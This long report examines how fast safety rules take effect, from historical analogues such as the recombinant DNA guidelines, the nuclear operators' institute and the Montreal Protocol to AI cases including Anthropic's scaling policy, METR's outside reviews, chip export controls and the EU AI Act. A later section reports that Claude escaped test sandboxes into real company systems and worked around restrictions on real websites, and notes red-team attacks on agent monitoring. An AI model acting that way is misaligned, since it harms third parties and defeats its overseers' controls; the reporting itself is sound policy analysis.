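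Congress considered several bills on the subject in the 1970s but passed none. The guidelines worked without a law because the NIH could stop funding anyone who ignored them, and because biologists were used to taking guidance from its committees. Laboratories also already used the guidelines' strictest precautions for the deadliest known germs.

Experience soon suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines included a procedure for amending them. The case is good evidence that a profession can adopt rules quickly, but it doesn't show that the rules prevented a disaster.

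Biologists had less success with a later pause. In 2015 leading scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit, which a new tool called CRISPR had made much easier. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that other researchers had known about the project and hadn't stopped it. The researchers of 1974 were a fairly small group with a technical question about safety, but by 2018 there were more people to persuade, more money was at stake, and much of the disagreement was about ethics, which experiments can't settle.

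### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Over the next two months, executives at other power companies concluded that they needed a way to keep one another focused on safety. William Lee, one of their leaders, told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they had assumed a plant was safe if it complied with regulations (*Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). In October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

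By March 1980 the institute had a budget of $11 million. Of about 64 eligible companies, 54 had paid their share and none had refused. But the institute had only 36 staff, 11 of them on loan, and no finished method of inspection. Its president said the first inspections would be trial runs because the inspectors were still learning.

The institute's mature system depends largely on peer pressure. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. Teams of about 20 people, many borrowed from other power companies, inspected every nuclear site every two years. The institute's president met the companies' chief executives in private at an annual conference and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.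 The industry's own insurer also saw the grades and charged less to insure the better sites. A company that left the institute would probably have lost that insurance.

The institute didn't have this influence at first. In 1980 companies could buy the new insurance before anyone had inspected them. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work. The federal regulator eventually shut the plant down, and a panel convened by the institute condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. By 1988 several of the owner's top executives had lost their jobs. Founding the institute took less than a year, but it needed almost another decade to show it could discipline a member.

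American plants became safer over the following 30 years. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, for example. The commission on the oil spill thought the institute had helped, but the federal regulator was inspecting the same plants, so it's hard to say how much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body can be impartial when the companies it inspects pay for it.

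After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them, and none could operate without a federal licence. They could also use organisations they already had. According to the National Academies, their joint research institute set up a centre to analyse the accident.

The commission expected oil companies to find cooperation harder because they were more varied, used many different technologies and had trade secrets to protect. But nuclear companies had also kept to themselves before 1979, so a shared threat can create some of the unity such a body needs.

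Self-policing has worked poorly where no regulator backed it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. During the 2008 financial crisis, its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

A safety system can arrive even faster when one organisation controls everything. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a new system of checks and certificates in 54 days. Before then, the Navy had lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. By the time of the commission's report, it had lost no submarine certified under the new system.

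### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. This layer of the atmosphere blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFC manufacturers attacked the science, but some of their customers acted quickly. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

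Progress then stopped for several years. New studies cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, stopped funding its research on substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

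The treaty became possible in 1985. In March, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes, the convention also allowed the United Nations Environment Programme to start negotiating a protocol to regulate CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the public could picture a hole much more easily than a gradual decline.

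DuPont had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, and in September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It wrote that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives (DuPont (1986)). It also expected to profit, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins and the substitutes would sell for several times as much once governments restricted CFCs. In September 1987, 30 months after the Vienna Convention, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

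The limits on CFCs were also in the interest of the United States, the country with the most influence over the talks. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* argues that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. American officials judged the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, very differently, and the paper attributes much of the difference between the two treaties' results to that contrast. Both treaties followed scientific warnings, so a warning isn't enough when the costs look too high to a country whose cooperation matters.

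The Montreal Protocol began with "meagre" controls, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). But governments had written the treaty so that they could tighten it. They later added more chemicals in five amendments and brought the deadlines forward six times. Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the chemicals the protocol controlled.

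### The partial test ban

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that the United States was bound to refuse. The two countries and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record at the time.

The main obstacle to a test ban was inspection, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Experts could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but the United States thought inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites to make sure nobody was testing underground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies. In September 1961 the American and British leaders suggested avoiding the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere. In August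 1962 their diplomats presented a full draft of a partial treaty, along with a draft that banned all tests. *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*, in Papers Past, reports that the Soviet delegate rejected both and attacked the partial version as an attempt to legalize underground tests.

Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and both then wanted to reduce the tension. They still couldn't agree on inspections, because Khrushchev would accept only two or three a year and the Americans wanted more. On 2 July 1963 he changed his position and said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and finished on 25 July, and the treaty took effect in October.

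The ready draft saved time in Moscow, but it had been available for almost a year by then, and the idea behind it for nearly two. Agreement came when Khrushchev became willing to accept it. It also helped that only three governments had to agree and that each controlled its own tests.

Leaving out underground tests made the treaty possible but also limited what it achieved. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was the public's main complaint. American military leaders supported it only after President Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Once the visible explosions stopped, people put less pressure on governments to ban the remaining tests. Negotiators didn't complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

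### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or reveals a danger, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The Three Mile Island accident is an example. Because the news reaches everyone together, people who benefit from existing rules have less chance to keep the problem quiet.

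John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained why only some of these events lead to new rules. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely separate processes: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and political conditions change with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when someone can connect all three. It usually closes soon, so specialists need to have a proposal ready, as supporters of the steamboat bill did in 1838. Kingdon's windows can open with events as ordinary as a change of minister, whereas Williamson's windows for reform were upheavals such as wars.

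Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) supports this by comparing earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. Seismologists and engineers had organised to promote better preparation for earthquakes, and Congress took up their ideas. No comparable group promoted preparation for hurricanes, and Congress concentrated more on relief for the victims. In another example, Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills. After the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed a law in August 1990.

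Kingdon's theory fits some of the fast cases better than others. It explains the test ban well, since diplomats already had a draft when the missile crisis changed the politics. It also explains much of the ozone case. But the nuclear companies founded their institute without a worked-out plan, then spent years developing its methods and authority, and the biologists of 1974 acted without any disaster. A crisis therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient, though it helps most when a proposal is ready. The theory is hard to test, because a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed.

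### Section 230 and the price of speed

A rule that arrives early can be hard to change later. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason to stop moderating, since a service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. That August the House of Representatives voted 420–4 for a remedy, which became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, nine months after the ruling. Under Section 230, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service can remove offensive material in good faith and keep that protection.

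Congress wrote the protection with message boards in mind, but it later covered social networks with billions of users. Both main parties came to dislike it for opposite reasons. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) explains that Democrats wanted companies to be liable for more of what they host, such as harassment, which would probably lead companies to remove more posts. Republicans wanted to limit the protection because they thought the companies were biased against conservatives. In the law's first 27 years, Congress made only one major exception to it, for sex trafficking in 2018.

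Speed is only partly to blame. Congress is unlikely to have foreseen modern social networks even if it had taken another five years. Many people also think the law has worked well, because it let websites allow the public to post freely without risking ruin in court. But Congress didn't set a date for reviewing it, whereas the Montreal Protocol and the recombinant DNA guidelines both came with a way to revise them. By the time the problems were clear, large companies depended on the law's protection and the two political parties disagreed about what should replace it.

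Rules written in response to a crisis can also be crude. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, gives the example of Germany's NetzDG, which she considers too blunt. This 2017 law required large social networks to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines, though Vykhrest doesn't offer evidence of how often this happened.

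### A checklist for fast rules

The table scores the four fast cases on seven conditions that could help a rule arrive quickly. The scores are rough judgements.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear operators | Ozone layer | Partial test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worked-out proposal was ready | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A body with power over those who had to comply already existed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
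| Few parties had to agree | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| They agreed on the danger | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| They could afford to comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others could detect a breach | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A recent shock had drawn attention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one condition was fully met in every case: those bound by the rule could follow it without giving up much. The biologists gave up some experiments for a few months, and the nuclear companies paid a small fee compared with the cost of another accident. CFC manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, and the nuclear powers could move their tests underground. In the last two cases, the rule also became possible only after compliance became cheaper or less intrusive. Advocates who want a rule quickly may therefore gain more by making it easier to obey than by publicising the danger further.

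These are all successes, so it helps to compare them with some failures. The 1962 test ban talks failed even though they had few parties and a ready draft. The pause on editing embryos lacked agreement about what was wrong. Section 230 would score well on most rows of the checklist, since Congress had the power to act, a bill was ready and almost nobody objected. The checklist may help predict whether a rule will arrive quickly, but it doesn't measure whether the rule is good.

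### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Vermeer compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Some conditions for fast rules looked favourable. AI researchers were often the first to point out the risks, as Berg and his colleagues had been. Building the most capable models also took rare expertise and enormous resources, as nuclear weapons do, so only a few developers would have to agree on a rule for them. But that number could grow if powerful models became cheap to build.

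Breaches are harder to detect with AI than with nuclear material, because inspectors can look for uranium, but a finished AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Vermeer's warning is based on the history of encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. For about two decades, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Determined users obtained it anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Some manufacturers built weaker versions to comply with the rules, and in 2023 researchers were still finding the resulting security flaws in radios used by emergency services. But AI also depends on physical equipment, especially advanced chips, which governments can track more easily than files.

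Vermeer found no consensus on how dangerous AI was. People could describe a nuclear war in detail and had seen photographs of Hiroshima, while the worst scenarios for AI were much vaguer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Developers, including some who had signed the letter, ignored it. Vermeer thought a serious incident might produce a different response, so this condition could change faster than the others. Even then, someone would have to turn the alarm into agreed rules, as the National Academy of Sciences and the NIH did for recombinant DNA.

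Nobody has the NIH's kind of power over AI companies, because most of their money comes from investors and customers. AI companies also compete with each other, while American power companies in 1979 mostly served separate areas and lost little by sharing what they knew. An inspection body for AI would therefore face some of the problems the commission expected in the oil industry, such as companies' reluctance to show their technology to inspectors from a competitor.

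A general pause would heavily burden any AI company that feared losing its lead, and Vermeer suggests that international competition may be the greatest source of risk. A narrow rule, like the one the biologists adopted in 1974, would burden companies much less.

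## Which AI safety measures can take effect within months?

Safety measures can take effect within months when one company or agency can adopt them alone, without a new law. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, halted a whole class of its own tests within a day. In November, California barred one company's driverless cars from the state's freeways days after two incidents there. But the company or agency can usually also drop such a measure without anyone else's agreement. For example, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise after 29 months.

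### Company safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework to tie precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and must add stricter safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold. At the level it calls ASL-3, these include software that screens questions and answers for weapons content, and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic left the levels for much more capable models largely undefined.

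This is a level 3 measure, and only Anthropic had to agree to it. The ASL-3 safeguards took effect in May 2025, 20 months after the policy, but part of that time passed before Anthropic had a model that might require them. Most of the evidence that they work comes from the company. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build more accurate screening. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

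Similar frameworks spread quickly. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By February 2025, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic. Anthropic credits its own example for the spread, but governments also helped. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the frameworks, which is the kind of feedback from level 3 to level 2 that Williamson set aside.

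On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment had given the policy much of its force and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now among the industry recommendations.

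Anthropic gave three main reasons: the political climate had turned against regulation, one company could not meet the highest security standards alone, and the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help resolve this, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. The pacing problem therefore affects safety testing as well as law.

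The promise had been weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent protection, so the strict form of the promise lasted about 13 months. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still regard the 2026 change as a broken commitment.

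Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy drops the promise but requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without also becoming more open.

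Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were already running at what it considered a reasonable cost. It dropped its promise about future safeguards that might have been very expensive. It also kept revising the policy, and lists three more versions by the end of May 2026. Frequent revision kept the engineers' boiler code useful for decades, but the code's users couldn't rewrite it whenever it became inconvenient.

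### Outside review

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability offers less reassurance with each more capable model, so a review like this has to be repeated about as often as the models change.

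The findings depended on what Anthropic let the reviewers see. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

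In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. It also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. This took about a month from the promise, or a year if counted from METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025. Only the developer and the evaluator had to agree, so this too is a level 3 measure.

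METR's deeper access to Anthropic did not let the public see more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published that November, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR on much of this, so its independence matters more as its access grows.

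Outside review has had some measurable effects. In May 2026 METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and METR expected the company to revise the public text. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October found more. The practice has also spread. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But evaluators can only publish their findings and try to persuade developers, who still decide whether to release a model.

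### Internal changes after incidents

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began checking transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, in which Claude tries to break into practice systems. Some contained signs that Claude had reached the real internet, and Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company later deployed software that detects a model's attempt to escape a test environment, blocks it and alerts a human. OpenAI introduced alerts that should reach its safety staff within 30 minutes, and an automatic pause if they can't resolve the problem in that time, according to Fortune (2026).

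Noticing the problem took much longer than stopping the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into real companies' systems. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the case, which was found only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The same-day halt came after incidents had gone undetected for up to six months, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a quicker decision.

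On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At least one of these actions happened in July, before Anthropic announced its new safeguards, so the suspension doesn't prove that those safeguards failed. The suspension, which Anthropic can lift at any time, immediately prevents one kind of harm, but it also makes tests less realistic for models that use the web in everyday work.

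Some of the summer's changes had a clearer end point. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. A condition like this is harder to abandon quietly than an open-ended promise. But the public learns about incidents such as Claude's unauthorized actions mainly from the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough and that governments should require reporting.

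### Government action under existing powers

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The main rules took effect within two weeks, though officials had worked on them beforehand. Congress has exempted export controls from most judicial review and from most of the consultation that slows agencies such as OSHA. The controls were mainly a national security measure, but they also affect who can train a frontier model.

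The rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reduced the communication speed and within weeks was offering China a version that the rules allowed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on about 2,000 of these chips. The Commerce Department closed the loophole in October 2023, a year after the original rules. Smuggling was another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

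The controls then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it agreed to allow sales again. In December it said it would permit sales of the much more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for it case by case. A broader rule from President Biden's last days in office would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule, two days before companies had to comply.

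LawAI has examined how much more the US government could do without Congress. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, conclude that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models and their key hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. Existing powers could achieve parts of it:

- The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry.
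- Export rules control which chips and technology leave the country.
- Emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow.
- Agencies can attach conditions to federal funding.

None of these is a general power to stop an American company from training or releasing a model in the United States. An agency that interprets a 1950 law to cover AI could also easily lose in court, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

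In October 2023, President Biden used the first power on the list, the Defense Production Act, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. The government began demanding the reports about three months later. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Under a later executive order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. The law firm Haug Partners thinks the order's long-term effect may be limited because nobody has to take part.

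State agencies can act quickly where a company already needs their permission. Waymo runs driverless taxis in California under a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles. In the week of 9 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another seemed to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, though the order applied only in California.

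California tried milder measures before banning Waymo from freeways. After Waymo cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, the department imposed restrictions and required corrections. Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo must also show that its cars can handle emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

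The ban changed behaviour, but its effect on safety is less certain. Waymo says the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. Its own analysis found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so some passengers may now be making a riskier journey. But that figure isn't about construction zones, where the danger is mostly to workers who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The order still shows how a permit speeds up enforcement. No US agency issues permits for frontier models, so none could remove a model from use in the same way.

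### Purchasing and insurance

Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026, about eight months, to update their purchasing procedures. Safety conditions could presumably take effect at a similar pace, since they would also use existing contracts and budgets.

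A large customer can also press a developer to loosen its safety limits. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Purchasing power is therefore a fast tool for governments, but whether it favours safety depends on what the person in office wants.

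Fire insurers helped make electrical wiring safer, but some insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use optional standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A few specialist insurers offer cover to companies that pass safety tests, mostly for customer-facing products such as chatbots and voice agents. Insurers can use long records of fires to set prices, but they have no comparable record of catastrophic AI accidents, and the worst case could cost more than any of them could pay. Premiums may soon lead companies to make chatbots safer, but they are unlikely to reduce the largest risks much within months.

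### Do fast measures fade sooner?

The table compares six measures that took effect without a new statute. The lead times start from the public announcement or triggering event, so they leave out earlier private work.

| Measure | Level | Who had to agree | Lead time | Evidence of effect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework | 3 | One company | 20 months to ASL-3 safeguards | Screening for weapons content | Pause promise ended after 29 months, safeguards remain |
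| METR's employee-like access | 3 | Developer and evaluator | About 1 month | New findings, though mostly redacted | Too recent to judge |
| Halt to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | 3 | One company | Same day | The risky tests stopped | The company can restart them |
| Chip export controls | 2 | Federal government | Up to 2 weeks | Less access to the best chips, with gaps | Tightened in 2023, loosened from 2025 |
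| Compulsory safety reports | 2 | President | About 3 months | Companies had to report | Revoked within 15 months |
| Waymo freeway order | 2 | One state agency | Days | Freeway rides stopped | Still in force in early December 2026 |

Some of these cases fit the idea that measures introduced quickly are less durable. The safety reports began quickly and soon ended, because one president had started them by executive order and the next could end them the same way. But the chip controls began even faster and were still partly in force after four years, while the broader export rule of January 2025 gave companies four months to prepare and never applied.

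Anthropic's framework suggests that the burden on developers is a better explanation. The screening software remained after the February 2026 change and the pause promise didn't, although both came from the same policy. The company had already paid for the software, while a pause could have weakened its position in the industry. This explanation also fits the earlier cases of fast rules, where compliance was affordable. It doesn't explain everything, since reporting test results was cheap for developers and the requirement still ended when the government changed.

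Six cases are too few to show whether quick measures last, and all six are recent. It is too early to tell, for example, whether a measure adopted in October 2026 will last ten years. For now, it seems safer to ask who could end a measure and what they would gain than to assume that any quick measure will be short-lived.

### Can competition wear down voluntary commitments?

A careful AI company pays for safeguards that its competitors may skip. If it delays a model to make it safer and competitors don't, it can lose customers, investment and skilled staff, and less careful companies then determine how fast the industry moves. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive gave this reason for the February change, telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but add that a company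 that believes this should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own argument called for.

The main reply is that other people can make a company worse off if it breaks a promise. Amodei's version is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safeguards are practical and others have to follow. He lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost money but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Anthropic also had plenty of demand for its products when it made them, and a company that was falling behind might choose differently.

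Customers are probably a weak check on the most serious risks. A bank that buys an AI model cares a lot about leaked data and wrong answers because it would bear the loss, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

Staff know more than customers do and are hard to replace. In May 2024, within days of press reports about its exit agreements, OpenAI gave up the power to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. Anthropic now shares unredacted Risk Reports with much of its staff and lets them report suspected breaches anonymously. But staff don't always use their influence to promote caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, and it agreed within five days.

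Staff and customers can only punish a company for breaking a promise if they can tell that it has. A promise to pause if risks become unacceptable leaves the company to judge what is unacceptable, so it can break the promise without anyone being sure. A promise to publish a report every six months is much easier to check. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, if the cost is comparable. Competition could then improve safety, but the promise would help least with the most expensive safeguards, which competition is most likely to weaken.

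## How quickly can AI laws and technical standards take effect?

AI laws can take from one year to more than seven to go from proposal to full effect. California's law on frontier models took effect a year after a state senator introduced it. The last rules of the European Union's AI Act will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the European Commission proposed the Act. Technical standards have been a bottleneck. The first one for the Act arrived 41 months after the Commission requested it. The US Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026.

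### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" ones. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can have a loan, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, negotiated for the next three years and added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Counting from the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI regulation adds more than a year.

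Publication of the EU AI Act changed little at first, because each group of rules has its own starting date. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce those duties with fines until 2 August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)). That was 45 months after the release of ChatGPT had made such rules seem urgent, compared with 46 months for the invented testing law.

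The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Under the EU's treaties, a law is adopted once the Council accepts Parliament's position, so the date of adoption is 29 June. The Parliament's timeline instead lists 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it. The regulation is dated 8 July, when the two presidents signed it, and it entered into force on 27 July.

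That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, and the developer can keep selling new units of it. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The postponement therefore gives companies 12 to 16 more months to put systems on the market before the rules apply.

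The amendment took only eight months from proposal to legal force, so the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close and few members object. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. That time may be enough if the late standards were the main problem. But if Raposo is right, companies will make the same complaints in late 2027, and they now know that the EU is willing to move a deadline at the last minute.

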